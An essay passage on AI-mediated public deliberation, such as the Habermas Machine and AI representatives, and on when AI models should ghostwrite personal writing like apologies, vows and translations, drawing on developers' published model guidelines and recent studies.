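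The value of an argument or fact doesn't depend on how many comments arrive. The point about the £20,000 loss counts once, whether one person makes it or a thousand do. US agencies have to consider significant points that commenters raise, but the law doesn't require them to treat comments as votes. Politicians do notice numbers, though, and they can reasonably take many objections as a sign that they have misjudged how people feel.

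The council could survey a random sample of residents to find out how many object. If 60% of 400 residents oppose the closure, the true figure is probably within five percentage points of that. A survey is worse at showing who cares enough to act, so the council could also accept comments, limited to one from each verified resident. Campaigners could still give every supporter a button that generates a personal letter. Each letter would then count for about as much as a signature on a petition, although it would appear to be worth more.

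Attending a meeting in person is harder to fake, and giving up an evening shows some commitment. But the man nursing his wife can't attend, and a council that trusted only people who turned up would hear least from those who depend on the sitters.

### A machine that looks for common ground

Even if every comment is real, somebody has to read them all. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM drafts many possible group statements (32, for example). Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members then rank the top statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the machine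 uses to revise it.

Suppose five residents discuss the sitters and the machine considers three statements: close the service (A), keep it but charge people who can afford to pay (B), or keep it free (C). It predicts these rankings:

- Two residents prefer A, then B, then C.
- Two prefer C, then B, then A.
- One prefers B, then A, then C.

B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin. It therefore wins, although it is the first choice of only one person.

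The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Those mediators were people playing the role, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a good professional. Tessler and colleagues add that the groups were less divided afterwards, and that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, while those it wrote after the round of criticism gave minority views somewhat more weight than that.

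A mediator doesn't need standing of its own, just as the chair of a meeting doesn't need an opinion on the sitters. But it can shape the result by choosing which compromise people see. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Ruth might think it wrong to charge anyone for a sitter, and would rather have the council hear that disagreement than sign statement B. Tessler and colleagues reply that a mediator could also state what the group agrees on and what it still disputes.

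The participants also never spoke to each other. This lets people be frank without fear of embarrassment, but Tessler and colleagues accept that it leaves little room for trust, empathy and reciprocity. A taxpayer who wants to close the service could read a fair summary of the carers' views without ever having to explain himself to the man who hasn't slept. That may be acceptable for a short joint statement, but people who have to share the cost for years may need to meet.

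Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, grouping the tables into ten clusters of ten, and finally producing one statement for everyone. People could inspect the statement at each level. But if one person at every table held the same unusual view, each table's statement might leave it out as a single objection, and the final statement would omit a view held by 100 people. The extra weight the machine gave minorities might prevent this, but the idea still needs testing.

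People who haven't tried such a system are less enthusiastic. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, told 1,850 German adults that either a human or an AI would do tasks such as summarising contributions and checking facts. People were less willing to take part when an AI did the task, and expected the discussion to be worse. The differences were small (about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations). They were larger among people who saw AI as risky, and mostly disappeared among those who thought well of it.

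This doesn't contradict the DeepMind results, because the Germans judged a description, while the British participants judged actual statements. People who choose human comfort and then rate an AI's reply higher show a similar pattern. But people have to decide whether to attend before they can discover that they like what the AI writes. If 40% of a town's residents distrust AI and half of them stay away for that reason, while everyone else comes, sceptics will make up only a quarter of those present. The AI's statement will then misrepresent the town, even if it fairly reflects the views of everyone in the room.

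### Sending an AI in one's place

AI mediators save the organisers' time, but participants still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to save their time too, by giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. The AI would then be a participant, but it would speak for a person who has standing.

For the man nursing his wife, an AI representative could be better than silence. He could spend ten minutes explaining what he needs, and the representative could follow a discussion that lasts for weeks. People already send lawyers and union officials to negotiate for them without expecting to hear every word.

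But people also join discussions to have their own minds changed. Suppose the taxpayer's representative hears about the man's Friday mornings and agrees to keep the service. The taxpayer hasn't heard about them, so he may be as opposed as before and feel cheated when he gets the bill. His representative could show him the man's comment and ask whether he still wants to close the service, but then he would have to do some of the listening himself.

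## Which writing should an AI assistant leave to people?

An AI representative that shows the taxpayer the carer's comment and waits for his answer deliberately leaves part of its job to him. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude could do the same with writing, but they usually don't. Someone who types "write an apology to my girlfriend" gets a finished apology in seconds. Developers decide in advance how their assistants should handle millions of requests like this, so they need a view on when assistants shouldn't provide a finished text.

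### Four ways to answer Jamie

Suppose Jamie asks an assistant to write the apology to Kia. The assistant could just write it, on the grounds that Jamie is an adult and knows Kia. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, leans this way, describing the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". But Kia, who has as much at stake as Jamie, isn't the user. Nobody in the conversation speaks for her, and Jamie has a reason not to think too hard about what she would mind.

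Someone who puts Kia first would want the assistant to prevent a false impression, either by refusing or by insisting that Jamie tell her. LessWrong's moderators took this side for public posts when they required labels on LLM text, but their rule covered a single forum whose readers they knew. Jamie's assistant can't tell what Kia believes. She may already know that Jamie drafts everything with ChatGPT, in which case she doesn't need a warning. Jamie can also delete any disclosure the assistant adds.

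Others worry more about Jamie, who may regret having skipped the work. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its model, comes closest to this position. It accepts that people rely on Claude, but says it matters a lot whether they would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. Someone who needs working code, for example, may not want to learn programming. But the assistant has to guess from a few lines what Jamie will think in a year, and a wrong guess will probably come across as a lecture.

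Finally, instead of writing for Jamie, the assistant could ask what happened and put Jamie's answers in order. Tessler and colleagues suggested this kind of coaching for public discussion. It protects much of what Kia and Jamie could each lose, but it takes time, and the man nursing his wife had only ten minutes. A company whose assistant asks questions may also lose customers to one whose assistant just writes.

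### What the developers tell their models

In October 2025 OpenAI added "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec as a root-level rule, which means that neither users nor companies that build products on the model can switch it off. The assistant should "support the user's connection to the wider world", and must not form any relationship that weakens the user's ability or wish to have human ones. In one example, a user who feels misunderstood considers dropping all their friends. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the assistant asks whether the user has told the friends how they feel, and rejects one in which it invites the user to turn to it instead.

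OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, that added guidance on teenagers, including how the assistant should relate to them. The notes mention no change to the rule on real-world ties.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a similar aim. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while helping the person find other support in their life, and it shouldn't try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. The main difference is that OpenAI has a firm prohibition with worked examples, whereas Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to judge what would be good for the person.

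Both sets of rules deal with an assistant that might take a friend's place, as Leo might take Anna's. Jamie's request is different because the assistant supplies words for Jamie to send Kia and isn't competing with her for Jamie's company. If those words end the quarrel, the assistant has arguably even supported a real-world tie. OpenAI lists the subjects of the rule's examples as emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness, and none of these settles whether the assistant should write the apology.

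In another, closer example from the Spec, a user asks for a more engaging version of their introduction to a new group, and the approved reply begins "Hi everyone, I'm Fiona!" OpenAI included this to show that the assistant shouldn't trouble users with irrelevant developer instructions, so it is hardly a considered ruling on ghostwriting, but it does suggest that OpenAI regards such requests as routine.

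Anthropic's rules on honesty don't settle Jamie's case either, because they cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying if it argues for something it doubts. Jamie's apology would likewise be Jamie's statement, not Claude's. Claude therefore has to treat any false impression Kia gets as a possible harm to her and judge how serious it is.

The Spec also has a more general principle that could apply to letters: the assistant should help users find their own way in the world, "rather than overreaching and making decisions for them". If a user asks whether to break up with someone, the approved reply begins by saying that only the user can decide. But if the same user then asks for the break-up message, an assistant that writes all of it will make several smaller decisions for them, such as which reasons to give and whether to leave any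 hope.

### What the writer loses

The argument for protecting Jamie depends on AI use harming Jamie in some way, and one such harm is guilt. Hass and colleagues found in 2026 that people felt guiltier using AI for emotionally meaningful messages than writing the messages themselves. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, report that the guilt came from feeling that it is dishonest to pass off AI writing as one's own. If so, Jamie could avoid much of it by telling Kia about the AI.

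Telling Kia wouldn't make up for what Jamie might have learned while writing, for example that the joke in front of her parents had hurt more than the shouting. Nor would it make the message feel like Jamie's own. Carson and colleagues studied this feeling of ownership in creative work. Across three studies, they asked 651 people to recall something they had made alone and something they had made with AI, then answer the same questions about each. Most often, people chose writing or visual art. All of them used AI at least twice a week, so none avoided it on principle.

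The second study, with 250 British adults, had the most complete set of questions. On a seven-point scale, people rated how authentic they had felt at an average of 6.21 for work they did alone and 4.97 for work with AI. The averages for how much of their love the work contained were 5.60 and 3.92. They also felt slightly more guilt about the AI-assisted work, with an average of 1.84 compared with 1.41 for work they did alone.

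People had put less effort into the work they did with AI, which might have explained all the differences, so Carson and colleagues compared the two kinds of work while statistically holding effort equal. The gaps in authenticity, love and connection to the work remained, but the gaps in quality and intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) disappeared. If that is right, two hours spent on prompts wouldn't give Jamie what two hours spent on a letter would. The result also fits the idea that Ruth values Anna's attention rather than her effort.

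The evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody assigned people to use AI, so they may have used it for things they already cared about less. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or home project as their unaided work, but only 25 did so for their AI-assisted work. Someone who compares a blanket they knitted for a niece with a logo they generated for a club will report more love for the blanket, and the use of AI may explain little of the difference.

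Carson and colleagues also found that the difference in love statistically accounted for about 55% of the difference in authenticity. But people rated both at the same time, and "it contains love" and "I felt authentic" may partly express the same fondness. In the third study, the researchers tried to change how much love people felt by having them write about the parts of their unaided work they were passionate about or the parts they felt no passion for. This made no clear difference to either rating, so the study couldn't show that one causes the other.

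The extent of AI's involvement was only weakly correlated with authenticity (−0.13), accounting for under 2% of the variation. Carson and colleagues take this as a sign that any use of AI reduces authenticity. Another explanation may be that people feel less attached to the kind of work they take to an AI, even before they use it.

None of this would justify an assistant in refusing, for Jamie's own good, to do the writing. But it gives the assistant a reason to ask whether Jamie wants to try a few lines first, especially since Carson and colleagues cite research in which people who created things with AI later lost more motivation and became more bored than people who relied on their own efforts.

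### Does it help to start from the user's own words?

An experiment on replies to vaccine sceptics tested several ways of helping people write. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, recruited 550 people who didn't think that the risks of vaccines outweigh the benefits. Each wrote comments on two sceptical posts about COVID-19 vaccines, one based on statistics and one on a personal story. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

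- *Guided co-writing.* People could press buttons that gave them a hint or made their text more substantial, vivid or clear.
- *Unguided co-writing.* People could ask a chatbot for anything as they wrote.
- *Rewriting.* People had to write a draft of their own before the AI would help.
- *No AI.* People wrote alone.

They then rated their own comments from 1 to 7 for how effective they were, and for how well they reflected the writer's authentic tone and authentic thoughts:

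| Condition | Effectiveness | Authentic tone | Authentic thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided co-writing | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Unguided co-writing | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| Rewriting | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |
| No AI | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |

People who had any kind of AI help thought their comments were more effective but less like their own voice. Only those who used the open-ended chatbot also thought their comments reflected their own thoughts significantly less well than people who wrote alone did. This difference came mainly from replies to the posts with statistics, perhaps because people had fewer facts of their own to offer in those replies.

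That seems to favour getting a draft from the user first, but the guided and rewriting groups didn't score significantly higher on authentic thoughts than the chatbot group. So the experiment doesn't show that either design is better than an ordinary chatbot. The guided version also didn't really draw people out, because the AI often supplied the first idea. People began 51% of the sessions by pressing the button for a hint.

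The rewriting group is more informative, because Li and colleagues could compare each person's draft with the final comment. The drafts were much like comments written without AI. The AI usually kept the writer's line of argument, but made the comment longer and more complex and added factual claims. People who care about the subject may welcome these claims, but they have to check each one before they can vouch for it. A writer who reads a sentence from the AI and agrees with it may also rate it as an authentic thought of their own.

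Li and colleagues hope that such help will lead more people to speak up. Participants who thought their comments were effective were more willing to post them, but people with AI help were no more willing than people without it. The analysis also left out about 30 people who could have used AI and didn't, which makes the groups a little less comparable. The study didn't test how readers responded, and a comment on vaccines is very different from a love letter. No experiment has yet compared an assistant that interviews someone about their marriage with one that just writes the anniversary card.

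### A condolence note in Polish

Whether an assistant should write something for a user depends largely on what the user has already done, as three requests show. In the first, Marta, the sitter who used to come on Friday mornings, writes a note to Ruth in Polish and asks an assistant for an English version. She writes that Daniel always wanted the window open before she sat down. Marta has already put her attention and a small piece of her history with Daniel into the note, so the assistant should translate it without delay.

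The assistant should also resist improving Marta's note when translating it. When users supply sensitive material, OpenAI allows its models to translate or paraphrase it as long as they "only output material drawn from the user's own input". OpenAI wrote that rule to stop models from adding dangerous details, but it is also a good standard for Marta's note. If the assistant adds that Daniel is at peace now, Ruth will think Marta chose to tell her so.

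Accountability needs more care, because Marta can't easily check the English. Polish people often write *łączę się w bólu*, literally "I join in pain". "My thoughts are with you" is more usual in English, but "I share your pain" keeps more of the meaning. The assistant can choose one and explain the choice to Marta in Polish. If Ruth writes back, the assistant can translate her answer, which allows a reciprocity that might not otherwise have been possible.

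The assistant has little reason to suggest that Marta disclose the help, because Ruth has heard her English for months and will guess that she had some. Marta could enclose the Polish original, and Ruth might be glad to have it.

### Wedding vows from one line

Nadia types, "Write my wedding vows. Tom makes me laugh and his pancakes are great." An assistant can turn this into a charming minute and a half, but it will have to fill in the rest with what people commonly say at weddings or with invented details, such as a rainy first date.

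Promises are a harder problem than the invented date, because Nadia will notice the date and Tom certainly would. If the draft has her vow never to go to bed angry, she may leave that in because it sounds nice, but only she can be held to it, for as long as the marriage lasts. The assistant can't know which promises she can keep, or which ones Tom would most like to hear.

The assistant can help best here by asking Nadia questions, such as "What did Tom do the last time you were ill?" and "What do you want to promise him that you'll find difficult?" Two or three are enough, and her answers will probably contain half the vows. The assistant can then put her answers in order and keep her phrases, including the clumsy ones that Tom will recognise.

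The assistant could also ask once whether Tom would mind that Nadia had help. People judge the use of AI for wedding vows harshly, even when it supplied only ideas, but Nadia and Tom may have agreed to write both sets of vows with the same chatbot. If the wedding is tomorrow and Nadia replies "just write something", the assistant should write the vows. It can stick to what she has told it and offer a traditional vow as an alternative, which nobody will think she wrote.

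### Two hundred comments for the council

A campaigner who wants to keep the sitters asks an AI assistant for 200 differently worded comments against the closure. The cause is good, and every argument in the comments may be sound. But no resident thought about the closure to write them, nobody has endorsed them yet, and the councillors can't question the supposed writers because they don't exist.

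It would be better if the campaigner had 200 real supporters who would each sign a comment, since each of them has standing. But the council would still learn no more from each comment than from a signature on a petition, and the variety the campaigner asks for would still mislead it.

The assistant should refuse to write the set of comments and offer an alternative, such as drafting a petition, helping the campaigner write a single strong comment, or writing a short form that asks each supporter how the closure would affect them. A carer might answer that Friday is when they get to sleep, which would be new information for the council.

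This falls under OpenAI's general commitment not to allow the use of its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Under its rules on illicit requests, the assistant must also never question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. That makes sense here too, because a dishonest campaigner would lie. The assistant can judge the request by what the user asks for. A council officer who needs sample comments to test new software can say so, and the assistant can mark each one as a sample.

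Refusal won't stop someone who asks for one comment at a time in 200 separate conversations. OpenAI says that spam and similar misuse are hard to deal with through the model's behaviour, because they depend on what people do with a text afterwards, and that it handles them mainly by other means. The council would still need its limit of one comment per verified resident.

### Is it paternalistic to ask?

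Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Refusing to write 200 comments isn't paternalistic, because it protects the council and the other residents. Suggesting that Jamie tell Kia about the help is mainly for Kia's sake. The charge of paternalism is more serious when an assistant holds back from writing for the sake of the user, who didn't ask to be taught self-expression. OpenAI says it makes as many of its rules as possible easy for users to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

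The charge has some force because the questions would burden some people more than others. A minister's speechwriter doesn't tell the minister to look within for the words. If assistants left personal writing to people on principle, people who struggle to write would lose help that people who write easily don't need.

But a good speechwriter asks many questions, because without the answers the speech could be about anyone. Nadia's assistant has the same reason to ask, and she can accept that reason even if she isn't interested in learning about herself.

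Most writing doesn't need this treatment. Suppose that answering a few questions costs the user c minutes, that there is a chance p they would otherwise regret the text, and that they would give up L minutes to avoid the regret. Asking is worthwhile on average when

p × L > c.

Suppose one person in ten would regret vows that an assistant wrote from a single line, and would give half an hour to avoid that. Asking questions first then saves the equivalent of 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes per person on average, which justifies two minutes of questions. If only one in a thousand would regret an email to a plumber, asking saves about two seconds, and people would be right to complain if an assistant questioned everyone who wanted one. These numbers are invented, and developers don't know the real ones, which is a good reason to let people skip the questions and to remember when they have said they don't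 want them.

Jamie might skip them too and insist on a finished apology. The assistant can write one from what Jamie has said, without making up memories or feelings, and leave a gap where it doesn't know enough: "I'm sorry that I ____." Jamie has to decide whether to fill the gap with the shouting or the joke.
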